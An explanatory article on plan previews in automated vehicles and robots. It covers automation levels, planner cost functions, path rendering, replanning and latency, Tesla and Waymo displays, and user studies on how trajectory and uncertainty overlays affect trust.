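# Predicted-path displays and plan previews in automated driving and robotics

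## What a plan preview is and who looks at it

A plan preview is any display, message or simulation that shows a person a machine's planned actions before the machine carries them out. Automated cars, driverless taxis, industrial robots and planetary rovers all have plan previews, which range from a coloured line on a dashboard to a software simulation of a whole drive. Some previews only inform people, while others require someone to make a decision before the machine moves.

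A driverless car pulls up behind a double-parked delivery truck on a two-way street. The only way past is across the centre line, towards oncoming traffic. The car's software uses cameras and other sensors to maintain a world model, an internal account of the car's surroundings and how they will change. Here, the model might include the stationary truck and a cyclist approaching at five metres a second. The planner, the part of the system that chooses the next actions or path, uses this model to find a way round the truck. Its output is a predicted trajectory, a sequence of positions and speeds with a time for each. For example, the car might be over the line after two seconds, level with the truck's cab after five, and back in its lane after eight. The car sends a picture of this path, called a plan preview, to an office, where someone looks at it and decides whether to approve the plan.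 That person is a supervisor, as is anyone else who can stop, change or approve a machine's plan, such as a driver, a rover planner or a factory operator.

Motional (2026), which develops driverless cars, described a real exchange of this kind in a letter to US senator Edward Markey. In an unusual situation, its car stops and sends remote staff some context and "a proposed plan". An agent can approve the plan or propose another path, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Even after approval, the car checks its surroundings again as it is about to move and stays put if something has entered the path. The industry calls this remote assistance, meaning advice or approval that a person sends from a distance to a vehicle that keeps control of its own steering and braking.

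The machine first measures its surroundings and builds a world model from the measurements. It then chooses a plan that scores well in that model and draws the plan for a person. The person judges the plan and the machine acts. By then the street has changed, and the cycle starts again. Because the drawing is based on the world model, it can repeat the model's mistakes. If the model is missing a cyclist, the planner won't wait for one, and the path on the screen will look clear. A supervisor can catch that mistake only with information from another source, such as the raw camera picture or the view through the windscreen.

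At the fifth step, the supervisor can approve the plan, refuse it, or send back a different one. She can also delay her answer to look for more information. A driver at the wheel can brake, which most remote assistants cannot do. Or the supervisor can do nothing, because she is busy, hasn't noticed, or assumes the plan is right.

### When nobody answers

What happens when a person doesn't respond to a plan preview depends on the system. A driverless taxi may show passengers its planned path without giving them any say in it, and it proceeds either way. Some systems require approval and wait until a person gives it. Others announce their plan and carry it out unless a person objects.

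Waiting for human approval can delay cars, especially when many requests arrive at once, as they did during a power cut in December 2025. In an explanation quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day, but some asked a human to confirm the safest choice. A spike in these requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting for replies. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) quotes one operator as concluding from such an episode that, at some places and times, the car should treat the junction as a four-way stop and go ahead without a reply from remote assistance.

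With a veto, requests don't queue for approval, but the supervisor has to be paying attention. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 42 metres in three seconds, so a three-second warning leaves very little time to react for someone who was looking elsewhere. Standing still is also not always safe for a machine that is waiting for an answer. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks on motorways, told Markey that if a truck's request goes unanswered, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

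### Levels of automation

The distinction between approval and veto goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people control remote vehicles and manipulators at different degrees of automation. Its ten-level scale of automation became the field's standard. The later, widely reprinted version is as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | When the person learns of the plan |
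|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | There is no machine plan |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Before the action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Before the action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Before the action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Before the action (approval required) |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Before the action (action unless vetoed) |
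| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person who asks | Afterwards, on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Afterwards, perhaps |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Never |

Plan previews fall on levels 2 to 6 of the scale, and most of the debate about them concerns the step from 5 to 6. No level covers the taxi passenger who sees the path but cannot change it, because at every level where the machine informs people in advance, it also gives them a say.

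Aviation has its own names for the two middle levels. The aircraft's automation waits for the crew to agree under management by consent, and acts unless the crew steps in under management by exception. The terms appear in work on cockpit design such as Billings's *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), a set of NASA guidelines.

Researchers still use the ten levels. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study from 2026, used them to classify what its participants wanted from robots. One care worker wanted a robot that takes an order, reports back and waits for the next order, which is level 1. Other workers would let a robot think for itself as long as they had the final say, which is level 5.

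The scale has critics too. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers should grade automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, since a machine can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another. Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the single scale "mind-limiting" because it treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. A car that computes its entire path unaided, previews it and lets a person replace it before the car moves seems to score high on both axes. But the person has real control only if they can tell a good path from a bad one in the time available.

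### Predictor displays and phantom robots

Previews predate machines that plan, and Warner (1969), in *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, traced the idea to Ziebolz and Paynter in 1953 and to Kelley's work from 1960 onwards. They were meant for vehicles, such as submarines, the first application, that respond to their controls so slowly or in such a complicated way that a person cannot work out in her head where the present setting will lead. Warner compares this to throwing a ball at a target. Accuracy falls with distance partly because the thrower's mental prediction gets worse, so people throw hard to shorten the time over which they must predict.

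The remedy was a fast-time model, in which a computer repeatedly solves the vehicle's equations of motion many times faster than real time, starting each run from the vehicle's current state. If the model runs a hundred times faster than the vehicle, it predicts twenty seconds of motion in a fifth of a second. The operator sees the predicted motion as a path or a few points ahead of the vehicle.

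Every such forecast depends on an assumption about what the operator will do next. The simplest is that she will hold the controls where they are, so she has to move the real controls to explore an alternative. Warner pointed out that this is a bad idea in an aircraft, because even a brief, abrupt change of pitch can upset the passengers and perhaps strain the structure. In what Warner called exploratory prediction, the operator tries an input on the model alone and passes it to the vehicle once she likes the result. In supervisory prediction, which is already very close to a modern plan preview, an automatic controller steers the vehicle and the fast-time model includes a copy of that controller. The person watches the forecast and may adjust the controller.

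Warner also ran an experiment in which people had to bring a simulated object with inertia to a target as quickly as possible. The controller had only three settings, so performance depended on when they reversed the push. With exploratory prediction, their timing was consistently accurate across conditions, and a forecast based on the current input did nearly as well. Without any forecast, performance was more variable and generally got worse as the task demanded longer mental predictions. Warner cites work by Bernotat in which even inaccurate predictions beat none, and Kelley's finding that a less accurate model is useful over a shorter span. But Warner judges a one-minute forecast unrealistic and possibly misleading if it assumes fixed controls in a task where the operator will have to change them repeatedly.

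Remote control had a different problem with delay. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* considers an unmanned submersible that communicates by sound. At about 5,000 feet, a signal takes one second each way, and the channel is so narrow that a low-resolution picture takes eight seconds to send. The operator waits about ten seconds to see the effect of a command, and by then the vehicle has moved. Verplank's solution was to overlay the old picture with a symbol that responded immediately to the joystick and marked where the vehicle should be by now.

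In simulation, operators without the symbol had to move very slowly to follow the course, and needed about five minutes and 40 pictures to complete half of it. With the symbol, they finished the whole course in three minutes and 23 pictures. The difference is large, but Verplank called the results preliminary. The simulated vehicle was very simple, there were no currents, and the study covered only one set of delays. NASA had considered the same technique for driving unmanned rovers on the Moon but, as Verplank notes, "sent men instead".

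Predictive displays for robot arms came next. *The phantom robot* (Bejczy, Kim and Venema, 1990) overlaid a computer-drawn arm on the camera view of a real one. The operator moved the phantom with no delay, and the real arm repeated the motion when the commands reached it. In a simple tapping task with a long delay, the phantom significantly improved performance while the arm was moving freely. The researchers thought general three-dimensional work would require two views or a stereoscopic display, presumably because a flat overlay gives a poor sense of depth. *Predictive Display For Teleoperation With Delay* (1992), by the same team, described a version with perspective and lighting cues to help with depth. A related paper by Kim, Schenker and Bejczy, *Graphics Simulation and Training Aids for Advanced Teleoperation*, extended the graphics to planning a task beforehand and checking for collisions,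 so an operator could find a fault in a motion before any hardware moved.

In most of these displays, the person chose the movement and the computer forecast the result. She knew what she was trying to do, so if the forecast looked wrong, she knew to change her command. An automated planner chooses the movement itself, so the supervisor has to work out the plan's purpose as well as where it leads.

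### Who is watching the car

How much a driver has to watch depends on the type of automation. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) summarises the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body, which run from 0 (none) to 5 (full). This scale is separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. At level 2 the car both steers and controls its speed, but a human driver has to supervise continuously and remains responsible. At level 3 the car does all the driving in defined conditions and hands control back to a person when necessary. Driverless taxis operate at level 4, where the car drives itself within a limited area or set of conditions and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all the driving.

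A level 2 driver can therefore compare the road in front of her with the path on the display at any moment. A driverless taxi has no such driver. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey stressed in a 2026 investigation that driverless cars still rely on remote workers in difficult situations. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They do not monitor the cars continuously but respond when a car sends a request, so a bad plan that triggers no request never reaches them. The car can use or reject their advice.

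Three terms from human-factors research describe what can go right or wrong when a supervisor looks at a plan preview. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around, what it means and what will happen next. Behind the truck, this includes knowing that there is a cyclist who will reach the gap first. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without adequately checking it against other information. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable the system is. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) argues that calibration matters more when a machine decides or acts than when it only gathers and analyses information, because the person then has to comply with a decision or refuse it. An approval button gives the supervisor this choice.

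The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of whether seeing a plan helps people stop bad ones. If two plans in a hundred are bad, a supervisor who approves everything is right 98 per cent of the time but stops no bad plans. Experiments on approval have to count the bad plans people stop separately from the good ones they refuse, and compare both figures with those for people who never saw the plan.

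## How a planned path is computed and drawn

A planner usually compares many ways past an obstacle before the screen shows one of them. It generates a set of candidate trajectories, gives each a cost and takes the cheapest. A typical cost adds up four penalties over every time step t of the trajectory:

J = Σₜ (a·Cₜ + b·Rₜ + c·Pₜ + d·Dₜ)

C is the risk of collision, R is rule-breaking, P is lost progress and D is discomfort, such as hard braking. The weights a, b, c and d set how much each penalty counts. Suppose the two candidates for the car behind the delivery truck are to pull out now or to wait for the cyclist and then pull out. The penalties below are invented and already summed over time.

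| Penalty | Weight | Pull out now | Wait for the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 100 | 0.08 × 100 = 8 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
| Rule-breaking (time over the centre line) | 10 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Lost progress | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Discomfort | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total cost | | 12 | 8.5 |

The car waits. If its world model had missed the cyclist, the collision risk of pulling out might also have been 0.01. The total would then have been 5, and the car would have pulled out.

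*From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) uses similar weights, with 100 for collision, 10 for clearance from other traffic, and 1 each for progress and comfort. Its planner also averages each candidate path's cost over several forecasts of the traffic, so it can choose a path even if that path goes badly in one of the less likely forecasts.

When a planner scores paths with a weighted sum, a path can make up for some collision risk by being quick and comfortable. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner et al., 2026) multiplies scores instead. Each path gets separate scores between 0 and 1 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and not driving against traffic, and a zero on any of these makes the total zero. The ranking of the other paths depends largely on a weighted average of time to collision (weight 7), progress (5) and comfort (2). Before any scoring, the system discards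 paths on which it predicts an at-fault collision within two seconds. If no path is left, the car brakes hard in a straight line. In simulated driving, this check and the harder braking cut at-fault collisions to 16, from 25 for each of the two planners that supply the paths.

One of those planners, PDM-Closed, builds 15 candidates from five target speeds and three positions in the lane. It simulates how the car's controller would follow each candidate and scores the resulting motion, assuming that all other road users keep a constant velocity.

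*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) describes a planner that can blend its candidate paths into a new one for the car to drive. Blending cut the collision rate from 0.13 to 0.07 per cent compared with choosing the single best-scoring candidate. A display of this planner's best candidates could therefore show several paths but leave out the one the car will drive.

The car carries out only the first part of the chosen trajectory before new sensor data arrive and the planner starts over. So the rest of the path, which is most of what a preview shows, may change.

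### From trajectory to picture

Display software usually shortens the trajectory to a few seconds and smooths it. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, the documentation for a set of driving software, gives a smoothing formula for the lane paths that a network detects in the camera image:

drawn path = (1 − s) × new path + s × previous path

The default for s is 0.1, and the documentation advises raising it if the lines flicker. By default, the software also ignores points more than 80 metres away. The same formula would steady a planned path, but the drawn path would lag behind any changes. With s at 0.8, a path that jumped a metre sideways would move only 20 centimetres on the screen in the first frame, and would have moved about half a metre after three frames.

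The software then projects the path onto a map or a camera image. On a flat road, a camera at height h with a focal length of f pixels puts a point Z metres ahead at f·h/Z pixels below the horizon. If the point is X metres to one side, it appears f·X/Z pixels to that side of the centre. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.4 metres up, a point 10 metres ahead is 140 pixels below the horizon, and a point 45 metres ahead is only 31 pixels below it. A sideways error of one metre is 100 pixels wide at 10 metres but 22 pixels wide at 45. So errors are hardest to see at the far end of the path, where the supervisor would have the most time to act on them. Texas Instruments uses a similar projection to draw tyre lines on reversing-camera images, where the lines converge towards a vanishing point.

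A map avoids this squeezing because it keeps distances in proportion. But it shows only what is in the car's world model or stored map, so it may omit a cyclist who is visible in a camera image.

Most displays leave out the rejected candidates and all the costs. The supervisor sees the same line whether the cost of waiting was 3.5 points lower than the cost of pulling out, as in the table, or 0.1 points lower.

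### Why the car may not follow the line

Replanning is the most common reason. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each new plan departed from the previous one in driving data sampled twice a second. For four camera-based planners, the average gap was between 0.54 and 0.68 metres over a three-second plan. The gap was much larger further ahead and in turns. Six seconds out, successive plans for turns differed by 2.9 metres with an existing planner, almost the width of a lane. The difference was 1.9 metres with the paper's own planner, MomAD, which takes its earlier plans into account.

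Some of these changes respond to real events, such as a car pulling out, while others come from noise. Bogenberger, Bürger and Nenchev (2025), in *Trajectory Planning for Automated Driving using Target Funnels*, trace erratic steering to estimates of the road's course that vary from one moment to the next. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) notes that a planner may also switch between acceptable paths if it chooses a new path in every frame, and adds a memory that keeps the chosen path's shape and adjusts only its timing.

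A planner's overall score can improve while its successive plans become less consistent. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), extra training raised a planner's overall score on a hard set of scenes from 50.8 to 56.1, but its score for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3 in simulated continuations of those scenes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *MomADv2* that sticking to remembered plans can mislead a planner when the route instruction changes, so their planner reuses only plans made under the current instruction. This reduced the gap between successive plans from 1.19 to 1.04 metres at four seconds but made no difference at six.

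Smoothing the drawn line is an easier way to make it steady, but it doesn't steady the car. It also hides how often the planner changes its plan, which a supervisor might want to know. Constant replanning also limits what a person can approve. She can approve a manoeuvre, such as passing the truck, but the planner will probably have replaced the exact trajectory on her screen by the time she answers.

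Transmission adds a delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay between its cars and remote assistants of about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 15 metres a second travels 2.3 metres in the shorter time and 3.8 in the longer. Cars that ask for help have often stopped, but the traffic around them keeps moving. The cyclist beside the truck covers 2.5 metres during a half-second round trip, which doesn't include the time the assistant needs to think.

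Even an up-to-date plan differs a little from the car's actual motion, because steering and brakes take time to respond. The delay varies between car models. *openpilot 0.10*, a release of comma.ai's driver-assistance software, estimates each car's steering delay while driving and uses that estimate to steer more accurately.

The line may also come from software other than the planner. In earlier versions of openpilot, a neural network predicted the path a human would take, and a separate optimiser computed a trajectory the car could follow to get there. For a time the screen showed the network's path, but the developers later switched to the optimiser's because it was closer to what the car would attempt. *openpilot 0.9.7* describes a later design in which the network directly predicts the curvature the car should steer. A single curvature value specifies only how sharply to turn now, so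 a longer line on the screen has to come from another output or from an assumption about what happens next. A drawn path can also be unconnected to control, as in a sample program in NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* that plots predicted trajectories on recorded video.

### How much time a preview gives

At 15 metres a second, or 54 kilometres an hour, a three-second preview covers 45 metres. If there is an obstacle at the far end of the line and the driver needs 2.5 seconds to notice it and press the brake, the car travels 37.5 metres before it starts to slow, leaving 7.5 metres. Stopping with hard braking at 7 m/s² takes v²/2a = 225/14, or about 16 metres, so the car would hit the obstacle at about 11 metres a second, or 39 kilometres an hour.

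For the driver to stop in time, the preview must cover at least r + v/2a seconds, where r is the driver's reaction time, v the speed and a the braking rate. With a 2.5-second reaction time and braking at about 7 m/s², that is 3.6 seconds at 15 m/s and 4.6 seconds at 30 m/s. Gentler braking requires a longer preview: about 4.4 seconds at 15 m/s if the car brakes at 4.05 m/s², the comfort limit in the benchmark that Le Large and colleagues used.

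Reaction time matters most here. A driver who is already watching the road and reacts in one second has 30 metres left, which is plenty. The calculation also assumes that the mistake is visible as soon as it enters the far end of the preview, where the projection makes it smallest. If the planner revises the path and the bad stretch first appears 20 metres ahead, a longer preview does not help.

A longer preview gives a driver more time, but its far end is less reliable. Song and colleagues compared MomAD's plans with the paths that human drivers had taken. The average distance between them was 0.91 metres at three seconds and 2.45 metres at six.

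### What learned planners leave to show

A modular planner, which has separate parts for perceiving, predicting and choosing, produces information that a display could use: a list of objects, a set of candidate trajectories with their costs and, in *Mosaic*, a reason for each rejection. Many newer systems use a single trained network to turn camera images into a trajectory. *openpilot 0.10* removed the separate optimiser for steering, and for speed in one of its two driving modes. A learned world model supervises the network during training. In the car, a display can still draw the path, but the optimiser's costs are no longer available.

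Some learned planners keep more information than the final path. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) builds explicit costs for collisions, speeding and discomfort into a learned planner and attributes its plans to those rules. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) uses a learned model to predict a separate future for each candidate path, then scores each future for safety, progress and comfort. In principle, a display for such a system could show the predicted outcome of a rejected path.

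*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model from NVIDIA, outputs 64 path points at ten per second along with a written chain of reasoning. A supervisor can read the reasoning as well as look at the drawn path, though *AutoE2E* (2026) points out that the text helps only if it has been shown to match the action taken.

Producing several paths to compare can be slow. NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in its test vehicle, but *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) measured about four seconds for one trajectory from a model in the same family on a DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer. Reasoning time rose almost in proportion to the number of trajectories. In four seconds, a car moving at 15 metres a second travels 60 metres, which is further than the three-second preview covers.

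### Previews as generated video

Some world models can generate video of what the cameras will see next, which a supervisor could use as a preview, for example to watch the gap beside a truck close. Many others produce nothing that a person could watch. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, divides driving world models into those that predict images, those that predict which parts of space will be occupied, and those that predict latent features, which are internal numbers with no corresponding image.

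A system's generated video may not show its plan. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), another survey, argues that a model must predict how the future changes with the robot's actions, and that realistic footage is of limited use for control if it doesn't follow from those actions. Such footage could do harm as a preview because it would look convincing. *From Forecasting to Planning* (2025) describes a driving model that generates a description of the scene and then a video of the future before planning a trajectory. The forecast doesn't take the car's action as an input, so the video shows a prediction made before there is a plan. *DriveLaW* (2025) criticises earlier systems in which video generation has only an indirect role in planning or runs in parallel with it. Its own planner uses the video generator's internal features, which should keep the footage and the trajectory consistent.

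Video also takes time to generate, and robotics researchers have been looking for ways to do without it. They work on world action models, which combine video prediction with action selection. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) lists four ways to combine them, two of which let the robot act without producing a finished video.

In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model to predict video but skipped the prediction when the robot was working. The model responded in 190 milliseconds, more than four times as fast as existing models that generate video before acting. On simulated two-armed tasks, it succeeded 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 and 91.3 per cent for two versions that generated future video first. Without video prediction in training, success fell to 83.8 per cent.

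*iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) found that this shortcut can fail badly on unfamiliar tasks. On simulated tasks absent from the training data, a model of the *Fast-WAM* type succeeded in 9.2 per cent of trials, compared with 96.7 per cent for one that generated the future. On real robots, the figures were 13.3 and 80 per cent. The two papers' results are compatible, since the gap was small when the test resembled the training data. The team's own model takes features from a single pass through the video network and nearly matches the success rate of full generation with about a sixth of the delay.

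A prediction of the future can be important to a robot's choice without ever being turned into a picture. A display could generate the matching video separately, but that would use up the computing time the design saves. The same trend appears in driving, where *ReDrive* (2026) uses predictions of the future only as a training signal. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) keeps a prediction at run time, but as a compact code for the robot's intention, which a person could not read without translation. *Action Images* (2026) instead represents a robot arm's actions as images from several viewpoints, so the pictures the model generates contain the command itself.

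## Path displays for drivers and passengers

The displays in today's cars are much simpler than generated video. They mainly show a line for the planned path and shapes for the objects the car has detected. The driver of a level 2 car can brake if the line goes somewhere it shouldn't. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi may see a similar line but has no pedals to brake with.

### Tesla's screen for drivers

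Tesla's driving system is level 2, so the driver has to supervise it. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's Model Y owner's manual, describes a touchscreen picture of the road and detected objects such as vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs and bicycles. The display highlights the objects the system is "actively controlling for". Blue arrows appear in the lane when the car slows for traffic ahead. A Tesla support page with the same title adds that a blue line represents the driving path.

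The support page describes the line as a sign that the system is on and doesn't tell drivers to compare it with the road. The manual warns drivers never to predict where the car will stop or continue at a junction, because its behaviour may seem inconsistent. But a path line encourages that kind of prediction. If the line ends at a stop line, a driver could easily take it as a guarantee that the car will stop there.

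The manual also cautions that the picture "may not be a holistic representation" of everything the system takes into account. A cyclist missing from the screen may still influence the plan. The driver can't tell from the screen alone whether the car has failed to detect the cyclist or just hasn't drawn her, so the display is a weak check on the car's world model.

Lane changes are one example of the car acting unless the driver vetoes it, without asking for confirmation. Once a lane change has started, the turn signal may not cancel it, in which case the driver has to use the steering wheel or another control. Checking the screen also takes the driver's eyes off the road.

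### Waymo's screen for passengers

Waymo's passenger screen shows the car's trajectory as a green path. *Trusting Driverless Cars*, Google Design's interview with Waymo's head of design research, Ryan Powell, explains how the company chose what else to draw. Other vehicles appear as flat blue rectangles, and buildings are dimmed. Pedestrians and cyclists are drawn in more detail, using the points that the car's lidar (a laser scanner) measures on their bodies, because riders liked seeing arms and legs move. Short messages such as "yielding to pedestrians" explain why the car has stopped (Waymo, 2019).

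Waymo's designers once drew nearby vehicles from laser points as well. The laser reflects only off the surfaces facing the car, so the vehicles looked half-finished, and the designers worried that riders would doubt the technology. Switching to rectangles removed this misleading sign of trouble, since a half-drawn van didn't mean that the software had misjudged the van. But a rectangle looks just as solid when the software's estimate is bad.

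According to Waymo, its phone app also shows a green line for the car's planned route to the rider and a blue line for the route to the destination. These lines show which streets the car will take, but not how it will get around obstacles such as a parked truck.

Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes the first major redesign of the in-car screens in years. What each of the car's three screens shows depends on which seats are occupied. A rider can choose a Calm Mode that dims her screen and shows only minimal trip information. She can also ask the car to pull over by speaking to Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Gemini has no access to real-time driving data, so it presumably couldn't explain why the car just braked.

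Waymo says it designed its display to build trust. That makes sense for a passenger, who can't correct the path but may relax if she sees that the car has detected a pedestrian. For a driver, more trust can be harmful if it leads her to watch the road less. Evidence that a display raises trust could therefore support using it in a taxi but raise a safety concern about using it in a level 2 car.

### Objects, predictions and the path

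Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, sort displays into three layers that follow the order in which driving software works. Detection overlays mark what the car has recognised, for example by colouring pedestrians red and vehicles blue. Prediction overlays show the predicted actions of other road users, with an icon above a pedestrian who is about to cross or arrows ahead of a moving vehicle. The planning overlay shows the car's own path.

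Each layer can expose a different mistake. A cyclist shown without any colour would suggest that the car behind the delivery truck had missed her. A coloured cyclist with an arrow into a side street would mean that the car had seen her but expected her to turn off. If the display showed only the path, the supervisor would see the same line across the centre of the road in both cases.

The 2022 experiment gives this some support. Participants found the reasons for the car's behaviour less clear when they saw its path without the detected objects than when they saw no path at all. When the display also showed the detected objects, adding the path made the reasons clearer.

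### Drawing uncertainty

Designers can show that a predicted path becomes less certain further ahead by changing the line's colour from blue to red, fading it out, or widening it into a cone that covers the vehicle's possible positions. A display can also show the software's raw output, so that a pedestrian the software fails to recognise stays uncoloured and the overlay flickers when the output is unstable. Simpler displays use a symbol or a bar to show how well the automation is working overall, but do not identify the object causing difficulty.

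In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) compared 12 designs online with 280 people. Each design used a single line, a double line or a cone, with colour, fading, both or neither. Each participant watched a two-minute simulated drive with one of the designs or with no display. No design differed significantly from having no display in trust, perceived safety or mental workload, though with only about 20 people per version the experiment could have missed small effects. Fading made the situation slightly harder to understand. One participant thought the double line could be mistaken for headlights.

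According to the paper's abstract, colour conveys uncertainty best, but this experiment doesn't show that. The researchers chose a coloured line for their next study partly because earlier work had used one, and they never asked participants to pick out the less certain predictions. The colours also gave little information. Each line's length depended only on speed, and the gradient stretched to fit it, so at a given speed the line ran from blue to red the same way whether the scene was simple or confusing.

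Two older studies, both from 2013, measured what drivers did. Helldin and colleagues showed drivers bars that indicated how well the automation could operate. According to Colley and colleagues, drivers who saw the bars took control sooner but trusted the automation less. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath tested a simple human-like symbol that appeared when the system reached its limits. Their drivers also took over with more time to spare before a collision but, unlike Helldin's, trusted the automation more.

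Both displays led to earlier takeovers, but the symbol raised trust and the bars lowered it. Someone who looked only at the trust ratings might have concluded that the symbol was useful and the bars were harmful. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the bars may have lowered trust because they didn't show what the system was uncertain about. The symbol didn't show this either, so this can't be the whole explanation.

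### Conflicting results on trust

In Colley and colleagues' 2022 study, 216 people in the United States watched a recorded drive through the busy centre of Ulm, Germany, and imagined sitting in an automated car. Each person saw one of eight versions, which covered every combination of the three layers, including no layers. Neural networks produced the detection overlay and the pedestrian icons, while the researchers manually added the arrows for other vehicles and for the car's own path.

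The second of the 2023 experiments used more realistic paths. Colley and colleagues showed 238 people a recorded drive of almost seven minutes, with the car's own path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. A person had driven the car, and real planning and prediction software computed the paths afterwards. The software predicted six possible paths for each vehicle, but the display showed only the most likely one, so if a van was almost as likely to turn as to go straight, viewers saw only one of those paths.

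The two studies' results conflict for both kinds of path. In the table, trust is on a scale from 1 to 5, workload from 1 to 20 and steering from 1 to 7.

| What the display added | 2022 study | 2023 study with recorded footage |
|---|---|---|
| The car's own path | Trust fell from 3.54 to 3.11 | Trust rose from 3.41 to 3.71 |
| Predictions for other road users | Workload rose from 9.89 to 12.40; the rating of the car's steering fell from 5.99 to 5.64 | No significant change in workload; the rating of the car's steering rose from 5.51 to 5.93 |

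Everyone in a given study watched the same driving, so the predictions should not have changed the steering ratings. But they made the steering look worse in the 2022 study and better in the 2023 study, in which a human was in fact driving the "car". A display can evidently change people's opinion of a car's driving without giving them any information about its quality.

It's hard to say why the results differ, because the studies differed in many ways. The 2022 drive went through a crowded city centre, and its prediction layer included icons above pedestrians, some of them wrong. The 2023 display drew predictions only for vehicles. The 2022 participants were also younger, at 26 on average compared with 36, and three quarters were women. Trust changed only modestly in both studies, by less than half a standard deviation. An earlier experiment by von Sawitzky and colleagues, which the 2023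 paper cites, also found that showing the car's path or manoeuvre raised trust, but its displays contained no uncertainty.

Some published summaries of these results are unreliable. The 2023 abstract says that predictions for other vehicles improved perceived safety, but the results section reports no significant difference. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, says the 2022 study found that showing the car's own path increased trust, but the study found the opposite.

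### Signs of overtrust

In the 2022 study, people who saw no overlay at all rated the car about as highly as the others on most measures, and sometimes higher. For example, those who saw no predictions gave it 5.65 out of 7 for recognising every pedestrian, compared with 4.51 from those who did. Colley and colleagues suggested that either people's opinion of the car was already accurate or they relied on it without understanding how it worked. They favoured the second explanation because the participants had only a moderate interest in automated cars and probably knew little about the software. If so, people trusted the car too much until the overlays showed them real software making mistakes.

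This is plausible for the pedestrian icons, which came from a real network and were sometimes wrong. It is less plausible for the car's own path, which the researchers had drawn themselves, so the loss of trust was not a reaction to a real planner's errors. People may simply have disliked the display. Predictions raised the rating for visual clutter from 2.53 to 4.16 out of 7, and the researchers mention a halo effect, in which a bad impression of one feature lowers people's opinion of the rest. To establish overtrust, they would have needed to compare the trust ratings with a measure of how well the car performed.

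Colley and colleagues still recommend offering all three layers and letting people switch them on and off. They doubt that manufacturers will show customers overlays that reveal a car's weaknesses, and suggest putting such overlays online to teach the public what the technology can do. Waymo's worry about half-drawn cars suggests that their doubt is justified.

### Trust over several rides

People's first reactions to a display may not predict how they respond once they are used to it. Jansen and colleagues had 50 people watch two eight-minute drives, a morning and an evening commute, on each of three days. The display used real neural networks to mark vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, and to predict whether pedestrians would cross. It didn't show the car's own path. Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, and perceived safety rose from 0.94 to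 1.60 on a scale from −3 to 3.

The researchers credit the display with helping to build trust, but every participant saw it, so its effect can't be separated from that of six uneventful rides. They do cite a simulator study by Large and colleagues in which trust stayed level over five days of automated driving. That suggests experience alone doesn't always raise trust, though the two studies are too different for a proper comparison.

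Half of the participants left written comments, and ten of these 25 people complained about incorrect overlays. One noticed that the software had marked a statue as a person, and another that it had missed "a handful of people at a bus stop". Others found the flickering icons distracting or worrying. A few asked for more information about what the car would do next, including its path, and one wanted to be able to take the wheel immediately.

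These comments are some of the best evidence that people can use a display to spot a mistake. But these mistakes were easy to check, because the video showed the people at the bus stop and anyone could see that the overlay had not coloured them. Viewers can't check a path line this way and have to work out for themselves whether the path is safe. Average trust rose over the three days even though the overlays kept making mistakes.

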